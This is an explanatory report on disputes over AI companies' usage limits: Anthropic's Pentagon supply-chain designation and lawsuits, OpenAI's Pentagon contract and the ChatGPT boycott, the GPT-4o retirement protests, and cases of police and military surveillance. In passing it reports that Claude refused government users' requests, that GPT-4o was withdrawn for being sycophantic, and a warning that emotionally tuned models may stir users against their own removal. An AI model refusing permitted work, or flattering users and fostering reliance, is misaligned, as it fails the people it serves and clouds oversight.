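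Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth met him on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February and threatened that the Pentagon might designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, cutting it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

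The two threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Anthropic as a danger and the other treats it as indispensable. A department can depend on a supplier it distrusts, but forcing that supplier to provide more software would be an odd way to address the distrust.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition.

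### What the government banned

The government took four separate actions, which had very different reach:

1. **Trump's order** covered all federal agencies, including those with no military role. The Treasury and the State Department were among those that began cutting ties within days.
2. **Hegseth's post on X**, a little over an hour after Trump's, barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, a company that sells boots to the army could not have used Claude in its payroll office.
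3. **The designation under section 3252** of the law on the armed forces barred Anthropic from supplying national security systems, as a contractor or a subcontractor. These are systems for purposes such as intelligence, military command and weapons.
4. **The designation under section 4713** of the law on public contracts, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, kept Claude out of the Pentagon's information systems, whether the department or a contractor had put it there.

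The formal bans were much narrower than most contractors could have guessed from Hegseth's post. The Justice Department told the San Francisco court that the section 3252 designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. They could even use it under a general licence to write software for a Pentagon national security system.

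*Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the 2018 law go to the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged the other three actions in the district court in San Francisco.

### The ruling in San Francisco

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked those three actions in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found mainly that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly. The Pentagon had accepted the same limits for two years and had praised the product. It raised a supply chain risk only after newspapers reported the dispute, and Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "rhetoric" in his post.

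Lin also found that section 3252, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, did not apply to Anthropic. She read the section as covering hidden attacks, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly.

The government's evidence was thin. It rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, dated the first business day after Hegseth announced the result. Michael was also the department's negotiator, and its rules assigned the risk assessment to a different official. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here."

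Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government dropped this claim during the case because Anthropic has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it.

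The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity. Lin also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the penalties. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The district court left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier, a right Anthropic had never disputed.

### The ruling in Washington

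The appeals court was more deferential to the government from the start, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it heard the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

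On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, rejected all of Anthropic's main arguments:

- **The meaning of the law.** The 2018 act covers sabotage and malicious functions, but its list ends with "otherwise manipulate". The majority took "manipulate" in the neutral sense of skilfully controlling something. A supplier could therefore be a risk because of "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).
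- **The evidence.** Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.
- **Free speech.** The majority thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that the department considered essential, and not because of its views on regulation.
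- **Notice.** Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision.

Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That fear is reasonable for AI in general, but the San Francisco record supports it less in this case. The refusals Lin examined occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute over the operation involved a question an Anthropic executive asked another supplier, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use of its model in that operation.

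Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that Congress had written the law against "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, fears that this reading will turn ordinary licence terms into grounds for exclusion. The group's members have an interest in the outcome, but the worry is sound. The same reasoning could apply to OpenAI if one of its filters blocked something the Pentagon wanted.

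| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct covered | An "adversary" who may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage and similar acts, or to "otherwise manipulate" a system |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Main reason | The government retaliated against speech, and open contract terms are not sabotage | The law requires no bad motive, and courts should defer on national security |

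The different wording explains part of the split. But the courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted, and no reading of the statutes can resolve that disagreement.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. The full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases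 since 2018.

The government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). For now, Anthropic can sell to civilian agencies and to defence contractors for unrelated work, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems.

### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic told the San Francisco court that, without court protection, the full set of penalties would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Reuters later described the forecast loss of billions as one the company says it has already suffered.

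Even a loss of $2 billion, about the least that "multiple billions" could mean, would be twenty times the $100 million a year that Anthropic could have received from the Pentagon agreement. It would also be about 6% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the early 2026 rate. Such a loss would hurt the company without threatening its survival, which may be one reason it was able to refuse.

The losses already incurred were smaller. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the designation meant for them. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that government contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Contractors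 may therefore drop Claude to be safe, even for work that no ban covers.

Any gains from refusing are harder to measure. Some ChatGPT users moved to Claude during the boycott of OpenAI, and Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly in the first half of 2026. The government cited this growth as evidence that the designation had done the company little harm, but Lin gave that argument little weight because her injunction had blocked most of the penalties since March. The growth also doesn't prove that refusing was good for business, because Anthropic's sales were already rising fast and most of them were to companies that wanted its models for other reasons.

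Parts of the government also kept working with Anthropic. In April the company announced Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, and offered it for defensive work. Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials on 17 April, and news reports said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. Although the administration wanted to punish Anthropic, it was evidently willing to work with the company when it needed something from it.

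### What other suppliers accepted

In May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, but not with Anthropic.

Lin thought the government had meant to make a public example of Anthropic, and fear of similar punishment may have led other companies to sign. That explanation fits Google, which signed two months after the designation, better than OpenAI, whose deal came within hours of it. OpenAI must have been negotiating before the designation. It may have known of Hegseth's threat, but it also had the ordinary motive of winning a customer that a rival had just lost.

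An any-lawful-use clause removes the supplier's written limits on lawful uses, but the model may still refuse some of them because of its training. In September 2026 The Intercept reported that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for a model that rarely refuses. This request goes further than the dispute with Anthropic because it concerns a technical safeguard as well as contract terms.

The military has good reasons to want fewer refusals. A military doctor may need to ask how a nerve agent affects the body, and a model trained for the public might decline to answer. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention made a similar complaint about Claude. But a model that rarely refuses would also be more likely to help with an unlawful request, leaving the military's lawyers and commanders to catch the misuse.

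### Who should set the limits

Hegseth argues that voters elect a president, not "tech executives", to command the armed forces. Katsas agreed that balancing the risks of new technology is a job for the president and the defence secretary. The Pentagon also denied wanting either disputed use. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it "has no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

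Michael gave a practical reason for the Pentagon to fight hard over the two uses even if it wanted neither. He told the court that in a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. An officer facing a swarm of incoming drones can't wait for Anthropic to answer the phone. This is the Pentagon's best argument, and it would apply whatever the company's values were. But it is weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic had no way to switch Claude off, so the officer could have acted first and left any contract dispute to the lawyers.

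Anthropic replied that it was describing the limits of its product. Amodei wrote to Michael that the proposals came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and said publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. An engine maker may similarly refuse to certify an engine for a use it has not tested. This comparison fits autonomous weapons well but surveillance less well, because Anthropic's main worry about surveillance was that Claude would be useful for something the law should forbid. That was a political judgement, even if many people would share it.

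Still, a company can make a political judgement about its own work without dictating to the military. Anthropic asked only to set conditions on its own product, and the Pentagon was free to reject them and buy elsewhere. Hegseth himself said it had many other suppliers. A lab would need something closer to a monopoly to have a veto over the military. If only one lab could build a system the country urgently needed, its conditions would begin to look like government policy, and the democratic objection would be much stronger.

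People can also accept the Pentagon's principle and reject its methods. Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who thinks Congress should set military AI rules, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. So did former service secretaries and retired senior officers, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which lists only one outside brief for the government. Elected officials may well have the right to decide how the military uses AI, but that does not entitle them to punish a supplier for refusing their terms.

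### What the Pentagon could and could not compel

The Pentagon could end the sale, and for now it can also bar its contractors from using Claude in their work on its systems. It could frighten customers well outside the law's reach, but it could not get Anthropic to sign. Anthropic lost the customer and kept both limits, which is unusual in a dispute between a supplier and a government.

The government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether the act can force a lab to supply a model without its usual limits. An order might have worked for the version of Claude that the Pentagon already had, since the limits were only contractual. It would have been much less useful for later versions, because Anthropic has to train a new model rather than update the deployed one, and the government would struggle to make unwilling researchers build a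 good model.

The Pentagon's power over a lab depends heavily on whether other labs' models can replace that lab's. In February, several rivals could do enough of Claude's work for the Pentagon to risk losing Claude. After Anthropic released Mythos in April, officials who had called the company a threat to national security were soon discussing how to work with the company.

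## ChatGPT's users: the return of GPT-4o and the 2026 boycott

The Pentagon can punish a lab that refuses its terms, but a ChatGPT subscriber can only cancel, and one cancellation hardly affects OpenAI. Users have twice objected to an OpenAI decision in large numbers, however, and both times OpenAI made some concessions within days. The first objections came in August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a popular model. The second came in late February 2026, when it agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks after Anthropic had refused the terms.

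### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's standard model for more than a year. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed most users' access to the old model. Protests spread on X under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI reversed course within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026), and gave paying customers GPT-4o back as an optional "legacy" model.

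*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August. About 27% of them expressed a personal attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One student told Sam Altman that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Many users also resented having no choice.

The posts came from only 381 accounts, while ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. But OpenAI could see more than the posts on X, including cancellations and complaints sent to it directly. OpenAI (2026) later said it had responded to subscribers, a "subset of Plus and Pro users", who wanted more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

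Users' complaints almost certainly brought GPT-4o back. OpenAI had removed it only a day earlier, had no other obvious reason to restore it, and says it did so because of the complaints. But this was an easy concession, because the model already existed and OpenAI was still running it for developers through the API.

### The safety concerns about GPT-4o

The users were asking for a model that OpenAI had reasons to retire. In April 2025 the company had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering and agreeable. A chatbot like that may encourage someone who is deluded or planning something dangerous. When GPT-5 came out, OpenAI listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among the new model's improvements over GPT-4o. In November an OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon, according to *The User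 Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026).

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to campaign against its removal. If that happened with GPT-4o, its tuning partly explains the strength of the protest. However, a company could use the same argument to dismiss complaints about almost any product that people love. The argument also applies less well to some protesters, such as those who had built their working routines around GPT-4o and lost them overnight.

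OpenAI then tried to limit the risk without withdrawing GPT-4o again. In September, within two months of restoring the model, it began moving some sensitive or emotional conversations to a different one, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Subscribers who had won GPT-4o back could therefore lose it mid-conversation, when emotional reliance mattered most.

### Why the second protest failed

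On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, six months after restoring it, and this time it did not reverse the decision.

Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026 and found that activity peaked around the February retirement. Users protested more in February than in August, so the volume of protest can't explain why only the August protest succeeded.

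OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If OpenAI had 800 million users, that would be 800,000 people. Free users couldn't choose GPT-4o, so the share among those who could was probably higher. For example, if one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers.

Even so, few customers still depended on the model, and OpenAI had dealt with some of their earlier objections. It gave two weeks' notice, and it had made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 warmer and let users adjust the models' tone. OpenAI says the August complaints directly shaped those changes. It had a motive to say so while taking the old model away, but the changes match what users had asked for and may be the protest's most lasting result.

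OpenAI may also have learned that these customers were unlikely to leave. Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about switching to another model or finding another way to keep using GPT-4o. In Hirschman's terms, the users had strong voice and loyalty but a weak threat of exit. The posts are not conclusive evidence of this, because people who had already moved to a rival had less reason to keep posting under the hashtag.

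Some users tried a partial exit by building their own replacements for GPT-4o, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. On 17 February, OpenAI removed from its API the version of GPT-4o closest to the one in ChatGPT, but left an older version available to developers.

### OpenAI's first terms with the Pentagon

Two weeks after GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement. It published part of the contract on 28 February in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), using the Trump administration's name for the department. The contract let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", which Anthropic had refused to allow without exceptions. OpenAI said it still barred the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions,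 such as social credit scores.

The published text tied these limits to existing law and Pentagon policy. It barred the model from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law or policy required human control. It also barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information.

Critics quickly pointed out that these terms did not mention data bought from brokers. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, has bought smartphone location data without a warrant and holds that it doesn't need one, according to Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained*. If the law allowed the Pentagon to analyse such records with AI, the contract might too.

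Altman and his colleagues took questions on X that weekend. He admitted that the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good". When asked about bought data, Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, replied, "We can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). She added that the contract still prohibited mass domestic surveillance.

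### The amendment

On Monday 2 March OpenAI published additional wording on bought data. Altman told staff the company shouldn't have hurried to announce the deal on Friday. He said OpenAI had been trying to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the labs, but "it just looked opportunistic and sloppy".

| | First terms | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information" | The model "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
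| Data bought from brokers | Not mentioned | No "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with bought data |
| The Pentagon's intelligence agencies | No exclusion in the published text | No use by agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) without a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent direction by the model where law or policy requires human control | Unchanged |

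The amendment substantially changed the terms on bought data. In the earlier example, an office uses bought location records to find out who attends certain political meetings. Under the first terms, the Pentagon could have argued that the records were not private information or that its monitoring was not unconstrained. Under the amended terms, it would have to explain why this was not deliberate tracking.

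The office could get much of the same information by asking the model to search the records for foreign agents, since the results might include the movements of thousands of Americans. EFF, the digital rights group, calls "intentionally" and "deliberate" weasel words because the government has long described its collection of Americans' communications as incidental to spying on foreigners. Tillipman, the procurement lawyer, warns that "intentionally" may defeat the prohibition, because the contract does not define domestic surveillance or include rules for handling information about Americans that turns up as a by-product.

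She also thinks the phrase "consistent with applicable laws" lets the Pentagon decide what the ban means, whereas Anthropic had wanted limits it could enforce itself.

OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they stand today, so a later change to those rules would not loosen the contract's limits. Charlie Bullock, the LawAI researcher, said before the amendment that the published text seemed to bind the Pentagon to current readings of surveillance law, but he thought the department could still change its own policy on autonomous weapons. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) argues that "lawful purposes" ordinarily means what is lawful when the customer uses the product, not when it signs. On that reading, a new Pentagon policy could permit weapons that the current one forbids.

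The exclusion of intelligence agencies is easier to apply, since an agency either has access or doesn't. It covers the NSA and presumably the Defense Intelligence Agency, but may not cover their close partners. Poulson found that OpenAI already had a $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, when it announced the exclusion. Paul Nakasone, an OpenAI board member, used to run Cyber Command and the NSA at the same time.

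OpenAI's control of its own filters may matter more than any of this wording. Tillipman (2026) argues in a university paper that this control could restrict the Pentagon more in practice than the contract terms Anthropic wanted.

Outsiders can't check much of this. The two sides had not formally signed the new wording when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported it. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that in September a lawsuit brought to light a version of the contract dated 27 February, before the amendment. The government had blacked out its whole section on "System Oversight". OpenAI told The Intercept that its limits are in the signed agreement.

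The same lawsuit brought to light a document in which the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was a Pentagon draft and that it rejected the phrase. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. If OpenAI's account is right, the company refused a direct request to weaken its filters, but if the lawyer's first answer was right, it gave up much of its best safeguard.

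### How large was the boycott?

The QuitGPT campaign urged people to stop using ChatGPT. Its organisers publicised a count of pledges, which is weak evidence of how many people stopped. Someone who pledges may not have an account, may never cancel, or may cancel and return a week later. Even if a million people had pledged and all had left for good, they would have been about one in 800 of ChatGPT's users.

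The most widely quoted figure comes from the market research firm Sensor Tower. Lee (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* that American users' uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% on Saturday 28 February, to nearly four times Friday's number.

Sensor Tower compared this with an average daily rise of 9% over the previous 30 days, which is a misleading baseline. If uninstalls had grown by 9% every day, they would have increased thirteenfold in a month. The average is high because percentage rises and falls don't cancel out. If uninstalls go from 100 to 150 and back to 100, the changes are +50% and −33%, which average about +8% even though uninstalls are back where they started.

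A better figure from the same report compares the four days from 28 February to 3 March with the previous 30 days. Average daily uninstalls rose by 200%, which added eight ordinary days' worth of uninstalls over the four days. Users did react, but Sensor Tower published only percentages, which don't show how many people left. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription, and people can still use ChatGPT in a browser.

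The number of people using the app changed much less. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday, but some of that drop was probably because fewer people work or study on weekends. The number was down only 2% from the previous week.

Claude gained a great deal by its own standards. It reached first place in Apple's American App Store on 28 February, and on 2 March it had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. Its in-app subscription revenue rose 28% on the Friday and another 25% on the Saturday, so some newcomers were willing to pay.

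But an App Store ranking reflects new downloads, and a much smaller app can rank first for a few days. Claude had also climbed from 124th on 28 January to the twenties by 22 February, before OpenAI made its deal, so most of the rise came before the boycott. On Monday 2 March, Claude's daily users worldwide grew by 10% and ChatGPT's by 3%. Sensor Tower put ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times the size of Claude's, so ChatGPT probably added about 18 times as many users as Claude that day.

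Any lasting loss of users from the boycott was too small to stop OpenAI's growth. Altman said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion across the company in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026, an increase of up to 50%. The second figure may include people who use only its other products, and OpenAI might have grown faster without the boycott. Both totals also count free users, whose departure costs OpenAI much less than a subscriber's.

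### What caused the amendment

The boycott could have influenced OpenAI even if few users left for good. On 2 March its managers didn't know the losses would be small, but they could see uninstalls climbing, more than 5,000 one-star reviews in a day and a rival at the top of the App Store. OpenAI still earned much of its revenue from consumers, so it had good reason to worry.

But OpenAI's own staff were objecting that same weekend. Leo Gao, who works on AI alignment there, publicly called the contract's extra restrictions "window dressing". Dozens of colleagues had already signed the open letter supporting Anthropic's limits, and Kahn thought Altman's public answers were partly meant to reassure employees. After the amendment, the researcher Noam Brown said the first wording had "left legitimate questions unanswered", especially about new kinds of legal surveillance, according to TechRadar.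 Caitlin Kalinowski, the head of robotics, resigned after the amendment, so her departure can't have caused it, though managers may have feared resignations like hers.

Journalists and lawyers were also pressing OpenAI, and the amendment fit their complaints best. They were asking about bought data and intelligence agencies, the two subjects the new wording covered, while the boycotters wanted people to leave ChatGPT. Users may have made the problem urgent, but most of the amendment's substance came from the journalists and lawyers.

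Anthropic's part is harder to separate from the others. Because it had refused, people could compare OpenAI with it, and unhappy users could switch to Claude. If Anthropic had not just turned down similar terms, the phrase "all lawful purposes" might have attracted much less attention.

OpenAI probably had not planned the amendment before the backlash, and the Pentagon did not impose it. On Saturday OpenAI was still defending the first wording, and Mulligan was saying that the company could not protect against purchases of data. By Monday OpenAI had new wording on that point, and Axios reported that Altman had approached Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, to ask for the change. Users, staff, reporters and lawyers all objected within the same three days, so it isn't possible to tell from the dates which group mattered most. Tillipman credits both the staff letter and the boycott,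 and the public evidence doesn't support a more specific conclusion.

The Pentagon also had reasons to agree. It had just cut off Anthropic and wanted another supplier, and it maintained that it did not intend to spy on Americans. An official told Axios that the new language proved the dispute with Anthropic "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". The department could also make this concession without giving up its permission for all lawful uses.

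Google's agreement in April is a rough comparison. Its staff also protested, and lawyers criticised its wording, but Google faced no consumer campaign on this scale and did not publicly amend its terms. That is some evidence that ChatGPT's users made a difference, but it is limited because Google never announced its contract and the Pentagon had by then shown what it might do to a company that resisted.

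The pressure did not stop the sale or give OpenAI's staff a say in how the military uses the models. "You do not get to make operational decisions," Altman told them at a meeting that week. In August the Pentagon added a ChatGPT product to its approved tools for unclassified work, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026).

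## Other disputed uses: facial recognition, Israeli military surveillance and Project Nimbus

OpenAI rewrote its Pentagon terms within three days of announcing them, but campaigns over police and military uses of other kinds of AI have usually taken years. Three of these campaigns concern companies that also build or resell advanced models. They are about police use of facial recognition from IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, which the companies limited in 2020; an Israeli intelligence unit's use of Microsoft services, some of which Microsoft cut off in 2025; and Project Nimbus, the Israeli government's cloud contract with Google and Amazon.

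### Police facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares a face in a photo or video with a database of known faces, and police use it to identify suspects. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) revealed that Amazon was selling its version, Rekognition, to American police. The ACLU and other civil rights groups asked Amazon to stop, and some employees made the same request to Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, but Amazon kept selling it.

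Critics had evidence that facial recognition software made serious errors. In 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that IBM's software got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong about 35% of the time and Microsoft's about 21%, while both made errors on fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men. In an ACLU test, Amazon's Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots. Amazon replied that the ACLU had accepted matches at 80% confidence, when police should use 99%. That was a fair criticism, but Amazon did not require police to use the stricter setting.

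The companies acted only after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd on 25 May 2020 and protests against police racism spread across the country. On 8 June, IBM told Congress it no longer sold general-purpose facial recognition. Two days later Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of Rekognition, and the next day Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until a national law governed it.

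The timing suggests that the street protests mattered much more than the staff letter two years earlier, although the earlier campaign had given the companies a specific demand to meet. The companies also gave up little business by setting these limits. Microsoft said it had no American police departments as customers for the technology. Police departments could still buy it from specialist suppliers such as Clearview AI.

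Amazon's pause has outlasted many voluntary promises. The company extended it indefinitely in 2021 and said in January 2024 that it still applied. By then the FBI was starting to use Rekognition, but Amazon said this did not break the pause because the service does more than match faces. In 2024 Microsoft's terms for the OpenAI models it resells also barred American police from using them for facial recognition. IBM's 2020 promise was narrower than it first sounded. In 2023 the company took a £54.7 million British government contract for a system that matches faces and fingerprints for police and immigration officers, and said this was consistent with its promise.

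A binding limit on facial recognition also weakened over time. San Francisco banned its own agencies from using the technology in May 2019, after 26 local organisations campaigned for the ban. Pi and colleagues report that a 2024 lawsuit accused the police of evading it. In March that year, voters had also weakened the city's oversight by letting police adopt surveillance tools first and seek approval within a year.

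### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's electronic spying agency. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) reports that from 2022 the unit stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, because it lacked the capacity to hold them itself. The collection was up to 8,000 terabytes and was held in the Netherlands, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, which carried the Guardian's report. Sources in the unit described its ambition as "a million calls an hour".

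A staff campaign, No Azure for Apartheid, wanted Microsoft to cut all ties with Israel and pay reparations to Palestinians. A group of 60 investors asked only for a report on human rights violations involving Microsoft's products.

In May 2025 Microsoft (2025) said that its own review and an outside firm had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its cloud or AI to harm people in Gaza. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees, but Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

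On 6 August the Guardian and two Israeli publications described the stored phone calls. This allegation was much more specific, and Microsoft's standard terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. Nine days later the company announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling. The investigators checked Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents and messages, but did not open the customer's files. They found evidence that supported parts of the story, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions.

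Microsoft had already fired some of the employees who had demanded action. In late August, police arrested seven people who had occupied Smith's office, two of them current employees, according to Dawn. Microsoft fired both, along with two colleagues who had joined protest camps at its headquarters, Daily Sabah (2025) reported. The company cited serious breaches of its policies and said the demonstrations had created safety concerns. That spring, it had also fired two engineers for disrupting its 50th anniversary celebration.

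Staff had also protested before the first review, which changed nothing. In August, the Guardian added a detailed allegation, which Microsoft could check against its own records, and Smith thanked the newspaper for it. He had an obvious reason to credit a newspaper instead of the people who had occupied his office, but the order of events supports giving it credit. Smith also wrote that the reports were based "in part" on sources outside Microsoft, which suggests that some sources were inside the company. Employees may have had more influence by talking to reporters than by protesting.

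European law probably mattered too. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* notes that this kind of use could expose the company to large lawsuits and fines in Europe.

Microsoft's decision did little to stop the surveillance. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, about seven weeks before Microsoft announced the decision. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Israeli military officials, who had reason to play down the loss, told local reporters that they had backed up the data and that operations had not suffered.

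The effects within Microsoft lasted longer. In May 2026 the head of its Israeli branch and several other managers left. Ynet attributes this to a further review of the branch's dealings with the defence ministry, though Microsoft said only that the branch's head was stepping down after four years. In June the company promised tighter human rights checks (Davies and Abraham, 2026, *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*). According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, these include a stricter review before it signs national security contracts and closer oversight of staff with foreign security clearances. Employees can now also report suspected misuse anonymously.

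The summary does not indicate that Microsoft has restored the disabled services. But the company still sells software, cloud computing and AI translation to the ministry, so the campaigners got only a small part of what they wanted.

### Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon won the Nimbus contract, worth about $1.2 billion, in April 2021, beating Microsoft, Oracle and IBM. The contract provides cloud services to Israel's public sector and military, according to Israel Hayom's *Israel signs $1B deal with Amazon, Google cloud services for public sector* (2021). In May more than 250 Google employees asked the company to end its contracts with institutions that supported violations of Palestinian rights, including the Israeli military.

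When a reporter asked whether the companies could shut down their services, Zviel Ganz, an Israeli finance ministry lawyer, said, "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no," as quoted by Data Center Dynamics. He added that they could not refuse to serve particular government bodies either. By his account, Google could not do what Microsoft did and cut off one military unit while keeping the rest of the government as a customer.

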